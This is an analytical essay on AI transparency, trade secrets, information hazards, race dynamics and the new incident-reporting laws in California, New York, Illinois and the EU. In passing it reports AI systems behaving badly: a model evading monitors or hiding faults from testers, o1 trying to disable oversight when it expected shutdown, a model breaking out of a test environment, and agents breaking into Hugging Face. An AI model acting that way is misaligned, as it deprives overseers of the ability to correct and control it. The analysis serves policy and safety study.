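Villasenor opposes broad transparency rules but does not defend every claim of secrecy. In testimony to Congress, *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (2025), Villasenor objected most to rules that would force companies to reveal a system's inner workings before there is any sign of a flaw. Villasenor argued that such rules would hurt American developers in particular, because they lead the field and have the most to lose, and warned that hackers would target any government database of AI secrets.

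Villasenor would let companies comply without giving up their secrets. When a regulator needs secret information, the government should expressly promise to keep it confidential, so that a 2019 Supreme Court ruling protects it from public release. In a lawsuit over harm, a protective order can let outside experts read the source code while it remains a trade secret. Villasenor adds that companies should not use trade secrets to escape liability or to stop engineers from taking their general skills to a new employer.

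These proposals would serve Failure Transparency quite well once somebody has been hurt and has sued. They would do less to prevent harm. Waiting for signs of a flaw is risky because outsiders may not see any until they examine the system's inner workings.

Other critics of secrecy want the law to exempt matters of significant public interest from trade secret protection, and Hattingh has proposed such an exception for AI safety. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, consider poor public understanding of AI a serious problem but expect these exceptions to bring "uncertainty, over-inclusion and ineffectiveness". They would create uncertainty because a company could not know in advance which files a court would consider to be in the public interest. They could be over-inclusive, since an exception for medical AI, for example, could cover the training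 recipe as well as the error rates. They could also be ineffective, because a company that loses legal protection for a file can still keep it secret unless another law requires it to publish.

Keller and Aplin would rather bring in third parties and create forms of "public-interest stewardship" for AI transparency. Presumably, people acting for the public would see protected information and have a say in what happens to it. This would require letting stewards inspect information more than publishing it, and its success would depend on who chose the stewards and whether they could speak out.

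To show why somebody has to inspect secret algorithms, Buccafusco and colleagues imagine a music service whose algorithm matches songs to listeners' moods. The algorithm might also covertly steer listeners away from artists who cost the service more in royalties. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does this, and a judge or agency that could examine the algorithm in confidence often lacks the resources to do so properly.

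They conclude that limits on secrecy written for particular subjects are the most promising remedy for now. Keller and Aplin would probably find this too close to an exception, but a narrow limit avoids much of the over-inclusion they fear. Vogt (2022), in *Show Me Your Secrets*, points out that an AI system consists of several separate assets, including algorithms, data and models. A rule can therefore require a company to disclose the results of a named test without revealing how it built the system. Requiring disclosure about data is harder because companies treat even a summary as valuable, and xAI has sued California over a law that requires one.

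### What a rival could actually use

Much safety information has little value to a competitor. Learning that Astra can evade a monitor does not help anyone build it. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2018 charter, predicting that it would publish less research overall but that sharing safety research would become more important. Levine argues in *Trade Secrets with Secrets* that even disclosing trade secrets about AI need not reveal a system's inner workings and can still help people choose and test systems.

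The distinction fails when a safety measure is part of the recipe. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of its training data to the way it graded answers during reinforcement learning. Other developers would need these details to make their own models safer, but they could also use them to make their models better products. Publishing the results and showing the method to an inspector would let the public judge the product, but rivals could adopt the method only if the developer shared it with them.

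Secrecy about failures does further harm because every company has to discover them for itself. Suppose four rivals in the invented example can afford to search until they find the recipe. Each has an even chance of trying any given bad recipe before the good one, so an ordinary failure wastes an average of $10 million per rival. But if one of the bad recipes produces a model that hides its faults from testers, and the developer that discovered this tells nobody, an average of two of the four rivals will train the same dangerous model.

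A warning would reduce the developer's advantage over each rival from $90 million to $80 million. That loss is small compared with the benefit of preventing two dangerous training runs, but the developer bears it while others get most of the benefit. Under Principles 4 and 5, the developer should give the warning anyway. If only one company follows them, it helps its competitors and gets nothing in return. If all five did, each could receive four warnings for every one it gave, so a duty binding all five could leave each of them better off.

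## The case for secrecy on security grounds

A company that hides its training recipe is protecting its own income. It may also hold information that people could use to hurt others, such as a record of how its model helped a tester plan a biological weapon. Defenders of secrecy on security grounds want to keep such a record from the public even if the company would lose nothing by publishing it.

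### Why payment cannot cure the harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided information hazards into types in 2011. The simplest kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard can arise without any details, because learning that something is possible can spare an attacker a long search. An attention hazard arises when somebody shows attackers where to look by singling out a fact that was already available. Redaction works well against data hazards but much less well against the other two, because readers of a report can tell that it contained sensitive information even when every technical detail is blacked out.

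In the invented example of the ten training recipes, publication cost the developer $60 million. A government that wanted the recipe published could repay that sum. It can't compensate for an information hazard in the same way, because the people who would suffer never agreed to the risk, nobody can identify them in advance, and some of them might die.

The developer's incentives to keep information secret are also less reliable here. A company that leaks its recipe harms itself, but one that publishes a dangerous finding may gain prestige while the harm falls on other people. Trade secret law doesn't prevent this, because an owner may publish its own secrets. So a security rule may have to stop companies from publishing some findings, as well as permit redactions like those in the state bills on safety frameworks.

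Secrecy can harm third parties too. A bank that does not know its encryption is weak will not replace it, and its customers never agreed to that risk. Harm to third parties therefore does not by itself justify secrecy. A lot depends on whether attackers or defenders could make better use of the information, and how soon.

### Six kinds of openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A company can be open about some of these but not others. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, so the practical question was whether more openness would be good. Bostrom thought it mostly would be in the short term, because more people could use the technology cheaply.

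Bostrom worried more about the long term, mainly because of competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can stop to do that work if it has a long lead, but in a tight race stopping would hand the lead to a less careful developer. The leader faces the same problem if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

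Bostrom therefore judged that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make a disaster more likely. Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed to him good for both people alive now and future generations. He did not assess data separately in his summary, but sharing it would presumably also make the race closer, since data is one of the few remaining differences there would be between developers.

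One argument for openness, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI, is that it makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom accepted this but doubted the further claim that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may all build systems with the same hidden flaw.

Leading developers now publish far less about their methods than they did in 2017, but Mozilla reported that they were four months ahead of downloadable models. A developer with that lead could not stop for six months to work on control without losing it. The lead might be even shorter without secrecy, but secrecy has not given developers the time that Bostrom's argument depends on.

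### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the race into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from 2013 that a journal published in 2016. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a fixed maximum. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
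- Safety slows a team down. The team with the highest score, meaning capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI, and the others get nothing for coming close.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. At a level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team would mind losing as much as it would mind a disaster.
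- Each team does what is best for itself given what the others do, and the teams cannot make binding agreements.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.3, team B has 1.0, and each knows the other's capability. If A chooses a safety level *s*, B can overtake it only by going below *s* − 0.3. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). B therefore has no reason to choose such a low safety level as long as *s* is at most 0.3/*e*. If *e* is 1, that limit is 0.3, and the chance of disaster when A chooses it is 70 percent. If *e* is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 percent.

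Now suppose neither team knows any capability, even its own, but both know that capabilities range from 0 to 2. Let *e* be 1. If both teams choose full safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but a tenth of its wins would end in disaster, so it would expect only 0.49. Neither team gains by reducing its safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

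In the intermediate case, a team knows its own capability, *c*, but not its rival's. With two teams, its best safety level is *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all the capabilities that chance could deal out gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 2, *e* = 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
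| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Its own and its rival's | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The figures for bitter rivals fit that conclusion. But real companies already know roughly how good their own models are, so a disclosure rule would move them from knowing only their own capability to knowing their rivals' as well. For the milder rivals in the last column, that change lowers the risk of disaster from 56 to 42 percent, because a team that discovers it is far ahead can afford to be careful. Publishing capabilities can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much skill counts.

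The result applies to information about each team's progress, such as test scores for an unreleased model or the size of the next training run. Publishing a training method is different because it changes the teams' capabilities. If publication cut A's lead over B from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster at *e* = 1 would rise from 70 to 90 percent.

The model does not cover the publication of safety techniques, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution that the model treats as fixed. It also leaves out disclosure to a regulator that keeps the information from rivals. It does not show what would happen if teams could check each other's safety levels, which they would probably have to do to maintain the kind of agreement that Principle 5 calls for. It treats development as a single contest with one prize, while actual companies release many AI models and can lose customers after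 an accident.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Much of the encryption that protects websites and payments depends on mathematical problems too hard to solve in any reasonable time. AI models have begun to make progress on some of these problems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government about this progress in private talks that began in the summer. They spoke to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

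On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the owners of national security systems to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected. Eight large technology companies backed the call for a faster switch.

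In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They named no algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

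Anthropic had published other AI findings on 30 November, about the lattice mathematics behind the new standards. These included an attack that nobody can carry out, because it would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use. Publishing that attack while withholding weaknesses that somebody might exploit is roughly what a company concerned about information hazards would do.

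The government reportedly wanted more than secrecy about the results. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It said the agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, get a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users could do. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such choices. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency has since disputed the reports of a pause and denied slowing AI.

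Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She welcomes closer coordination between companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that a dangerous finding may have to stay private while people assess it and protect their systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and she sees no way to confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument does not depend on that.

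The events lend Goldwasser some support. Two companies found weaknesses separately and a third was making progress, so others can probably find them too. One of the anonymous sources told Reuters that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Two months is a large part of that lead, though a lead in general-purpose models is not the same as a lead in code-breaking. The best argument for a pause is that China cannot steal results that nobody has produced. VandeHei attributes the fear of such theft to intelligence officials.

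Issuing a warning without details also caused problems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts guessed at what was missing. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main methods of web encryption were at risk, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might let ordinary computers attack a common type of encryption. Bitcoin lost much of its value. Soghoian fears that organisations will now rush to replace their encryption and break important systems.

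Foreign intelligence services can read the guidance and draw the same inference as Valsorda. The NSA could hardly have avoided this, since defenders need to know what to replace. So the warning probably gave skilled attackers a useful hint, while many ordinary defenders were still unsure what to do.

The case also shows how much depends on who receives a confidential report. The NSA intercepts communications, so unpublished weaknesses are useful to it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. Soghoian would prefer NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government, and would also brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

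### Secrecy with a deadline

Most computer security experts distrust systems whose security depends on nobody knowing how they work. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an army's cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later stated the same principle as "The enemy knows the system being used".

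*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* applies this experience to AI. It concedes that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but argues that designers who rely on secrecy feel safer than they are and miss corrections from outsiders. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so secrecy does not stop an attacker from finding it. Designers elsewhere also repeat the mistake because nobody has told them about it.

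Kerckhoffs's principle is a strong argument against secrecy about safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous requests only as long as nobody knows its design is a poor filter, and its developer would do better to let outsiders attack it and then fix what they find. The argument is weaker for a model's weights. Kerckhoffs allowed for one secret, the key, which a cipher's owner can easily change after a leak. A developer cannot get leaked weights back, and changing them means training a new model. The argument is weakest for something like instructions for making a pathogen, because these are not a flaw the developer could fix. Even if such material is never safe to publish, outsiders can still check how a company handles it, for example by sending an inspector to a secure facility.

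Security researchers have worked out a compromise for flaws that somebody can fix, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can repair it.
2. The two sides agree on a publication date, or the finder sets one.
3. The developer writes a repair and distributes it.
4. The finder publishes the flaw, so that everyone affected can protect themselves and other designers can learn from it.

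The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of software flaws from finders to developers, normally gives developers 45 days before it publishes a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the developer repairs the flaw in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days after the repair before publishing the details. A finder who sets such a deadline usually publishes even if the developer has done nothing. The arrangement depends on this threat, because a company that could keep a flaw confidential forever would have little reason to repair it quickly.

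Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the first of these steps with their cryptography findings, but they have announced no publication date. Ninety days would be far too short, because no single company can fix a weak algorithm for everyone, and all its users have to replace it. Telling all of them privately would effectively make the findings public. The companies could instead tie publication to progress in replacing the algorithms, for example by releasing the details once banks and other critical systems have switched. Without a date or condition, independent cryptographers can't be sure they will ever be able to check whether the threat was as distant as the government said.

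Flaws in AI models raise similar problems. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to all of those companies before anyone publishes it. If it also works on a model with downloadable weights, no fix will reach the copies people have already downloaded. A publication deadline can still give users time to add their own protections, but the finder cannot wait for a complete fix.

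### Sharing within a closed circle

Developers could also share dangerous information only with each other. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would do most for AI security. They ranked the sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. AI companies, other industries and government would use dedicated, trusted systems to exchange incident reports, intelligence about threats and lessons from past failures. The government would also share classified intelligence about attackers. Several of the authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, though it stands to gain mainly from other recommendations in the paper.

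The industry took a first step in March 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In the hypothetical case where a training recipe produces a model that hides its faults from testers, the developer that discovers this can warn its four rivals through this arrangement without also telling people who might want such a model.

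The racing model is a reason to be careful about what goes into these reports. If a company reports that its unreleased model broke out of a test environment, its rivals learn about the danger, but also that the company has a model capable of doing this. A neutral go-between could describe the flaw to the other companies without the company's name or the model's test scores. But with only five companies in the group, the others may well guess which one it was.

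In a larger circle, the source is harder to identify but a leak is more likely. If each member has a 2 percent chance of leaking a given secret, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with five members and 64 percent with fifty. But a small circle leaves out start-ups, foreign companies and academic groups, whose models may have the same fault.

The members of a purely commercial circle also share an interest in keeping bad news from customers, courts and the press. One company might stay silent about its worst incident, and the others could not make it disclose what happened. If they found out, they might also keep quiet, because the next incident could be theirs. Someone injured by one of their systems would learn no more than before. The circle could therefore serve Principle 5, on cooperation over safety, quite well and still do almost nothing for Failure Transparency.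 To avoid this, it would need a member that does not sell AI and has the power to ask questions.

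## The case for telling regulators first, and the laws built on it

Unlike a closed circle of AI companies, a government regulator sells no AI and can demand answers. Some people therefore favor a middle position between publication and secrecy, in which companies publish how they manage serious risks, report the most sensitive facts to a government office in confidence, and let the government check what they say. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws built roughly this way. The European Union's rules give the regulator more information than these state laws do, and the public less.

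### Trust but verify

An early version of the idea appeared in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to be open with the public about their safety work, but *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes an exception that let them withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would give more detail to trusted actors, including their home governments.

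Later that year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding safety bill, and asked three scholars for advice. In the report that followed, Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state trusts companies to write their own safety frameworks and choose their own tests, because companies know their models better than officials do. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and government bodies then check the companies' claims.

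Bommasani and colleagues treat two questions as central, namely what a company should disclose and to whom. Their answers depend on the kind of information:

- Companies can publish what their competitors already know at little or no cost to their competitive position.
- They can also publish general descriptions of a model's risks, especially risks that other models have already shown.
- Details of a specific weakness should go first to the people who can fix it.
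- Sensitive commercial information can go to the government, provided the government can keep it secure.

They favour publication more than the phrase "telling regulators first" suggests, because outsiders often notice harms first. Confidential reports are for the facts that aren't published.

They also doubt that transparency and secrecy conflict as much as companies claim. In their view, the industry is not yet at what economists call the Pareto frontier, where getting more of one means giving up some of the other. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so sharing it would be a small burden. That is plausible for a description of how a company tests its models, but much less so for a training recipe.

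Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report, was also the lead writer of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which argues that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". They may lock in a mistake if they write detailed rules now, but serious harm may come first if they wait. A disclosure law lets them act early without choosing a technical standard, and it makes companies produce evidence for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

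An office that receives reports from several companies can also notice patterns that no single company would. Suppose five developers each find one case in which a model concealed a failed test. Each developer might dismiss its case as a fluke, but an official with all five reports would suspect a common cause.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

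A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the level of capability at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards the company would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

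Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so OpenAI and Anthropic can probably meet much of the requirement with documents they already publish. SB 53 does not cover training data, which is the subject of a separate California law, AB 2013.

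The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

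Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The publication rules contain no procedure for the state to request that version, so the attorney general would presumably have to rely on ordinary investigative powers.

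This makes the "verify" half of SB 53 rather weak. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. It also protects some employees who report dangers. But it requires no audit, and the state can judge a company mainly by a standard the company wrote itself. A developer that promises little has fewer commitments to break, although it must say something about all ten subjects.

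### What California learns in confidence

The reports that SB 53 keeps from the public go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

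A company can use a powerful model for months before the public hears about it, and the model may misbehave in that time. Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 in which the model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism 5 percent of the time when it was led to believe it would be shut down. They argued that oversight should therefore extend to what happens inside the company, as it does for some research in biosecurity.

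All frontier developers, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

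Three of the four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident require actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The definition also leaves out most ordinary harm. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and one patient dies, the developer probably does not have to tell the state, because nobody stole the model, it stayed under control and the death toll was far below 50. The wording clearly leaves out most near misses, though lawyers may disagree about whether particular events in 2026 met the definition.

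The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

The cause is not one of the four required items. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but does not have to. So a company can comply fully without explaining why its system failed, which is the one thing the Failure Transparency principle requires. Officials at least learn from the report that there is something to investigate.

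Members of the public can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Incident reports, summaries about internal use and reports from protected employees are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

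The public instead gets a yearly report, which the office must produce from 1 January 2027. It will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Few companies train models this large, so the report will have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which company it describes.

### New York asks sooner, and Illinois sends auditors

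On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's definitions, including the four kinds of critical safety incident, and allows the same redactions.

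New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition may matter more than the number of hours, because a company in California could spend weeks investigating and argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident, while in New York the 72 hours would begin once it strongly suspected one.

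Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has long experience with confidential files. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the department may consider adding reporting or publication duties by regulation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a proportionate share of the office's costs.

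New York's first report to its governor and legislature is due in January 2028, a year after California's. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that these maximums were ten times as high before the amendment. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Illinois was third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first such law to require independent safety audits. The act takes effect in January 2027, but developers' duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

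The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the replacement text that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May, shows how the system should work. A developer reports an incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Once a year, an auditor with no financial interest in the company checks whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read the material on company premises, take no copies and limit note-taking.

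Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the May text, the state, which enforces the law, can also ask for access, but only to a redacted copy. The auditor, whom the company hires and pays, can see everything. The same text exempts any unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records law, which suggests its drafters expected the state to obtain some anyway.

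State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently deliberate set, with each state adding a part the others lacked. A company operating in all three states will need procedures that meet the shortest deadline, so 72 hours will probably become the working national standard in January.

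### Europe gives more to the regulator

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and adds that the European Commission can designate models below it case by case. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

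A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company that signs the code must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and the root cause, and the company must keep its records for at least five years.

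European rules therefore require much more than California's. The theft of model weights that hurt no one would have required a report within five days. The death of the single patient who followed a chatbot's advice could require one within ten days, if the model contributed to it. Because the company must also look for the root cause, the European reports come much closer to meeting the Failure Transparency principle, though only officials read them.

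The code also gives the public less information than SB 53 does. Signatories send their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under the California law, the public version comes first, and the state has no special right to see what it leaves out.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps judges interpret the law. When a serious incident occurs, the provider must tell the authority in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and within 2 in some other cases. The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. None of the American state laws described above protects evidence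 in this way.

Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026 under the act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. Under that proposal, Article 73 would bind almost no one until then.

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The protection has exceptions taken from the trade secrets directive, including one for people who reveal misconduct in the public interest.

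| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Exempt from public records law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt, including copies sent to other agencies |
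| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt, along with auditors' working papers |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, by severity | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Article 78 |
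| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Authority of the country where it occurred | Article 78 |

### The Paris Call and proposals in Washington

International commitments are looser. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The United States and China did not sign.

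Congress has passed nothing comparable to SB 53. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement around published safety frameworks and lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws on the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that any federal law must replace the state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

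The states have left room for a federal system. California and New York can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that chooses to follow it then satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York would still require a copy of each report. In Illinois, a federal standard would also have to match the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

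### Whether the laws produce the promised evidence

The case for these laws depends heavily on the claim that disclosure will inform later rules. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer in light of recent evidence. The first annual report on incidents is due at the same time.

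*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards, emergency powers to shut AI down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A lawyer discussing California's new bills with Newsweek pointed to a series of widely reported incidents, above all the one in which hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

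The events people cite in public are the ones they could read about, though officials may also have drawn on confidential reports without outsiders knowing. This is some evidence against relying mainly on confidential reports, because legislators have to persuade voters and one another, which is hard to do with reports they may not quote. An anonymised count of incidents would help them show that a problem is common, but not decide what to require, since the underlying reports need not explain what went wrong.

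The Carnegie paper is fairly open about such gaps. It calls SB 53 a first step and says California should develop its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### What the public loses

Someone injured by an AI system cannot use public records law to get the developer's incident report from any of the three states. Under New York's law and the May text of the Illinois one, a violation also gives private citizens no right to sue. An injured person can still bring an ordinary lawsuit, and a court can order the company to hand over evidence, but that person may never learn that a report exists.

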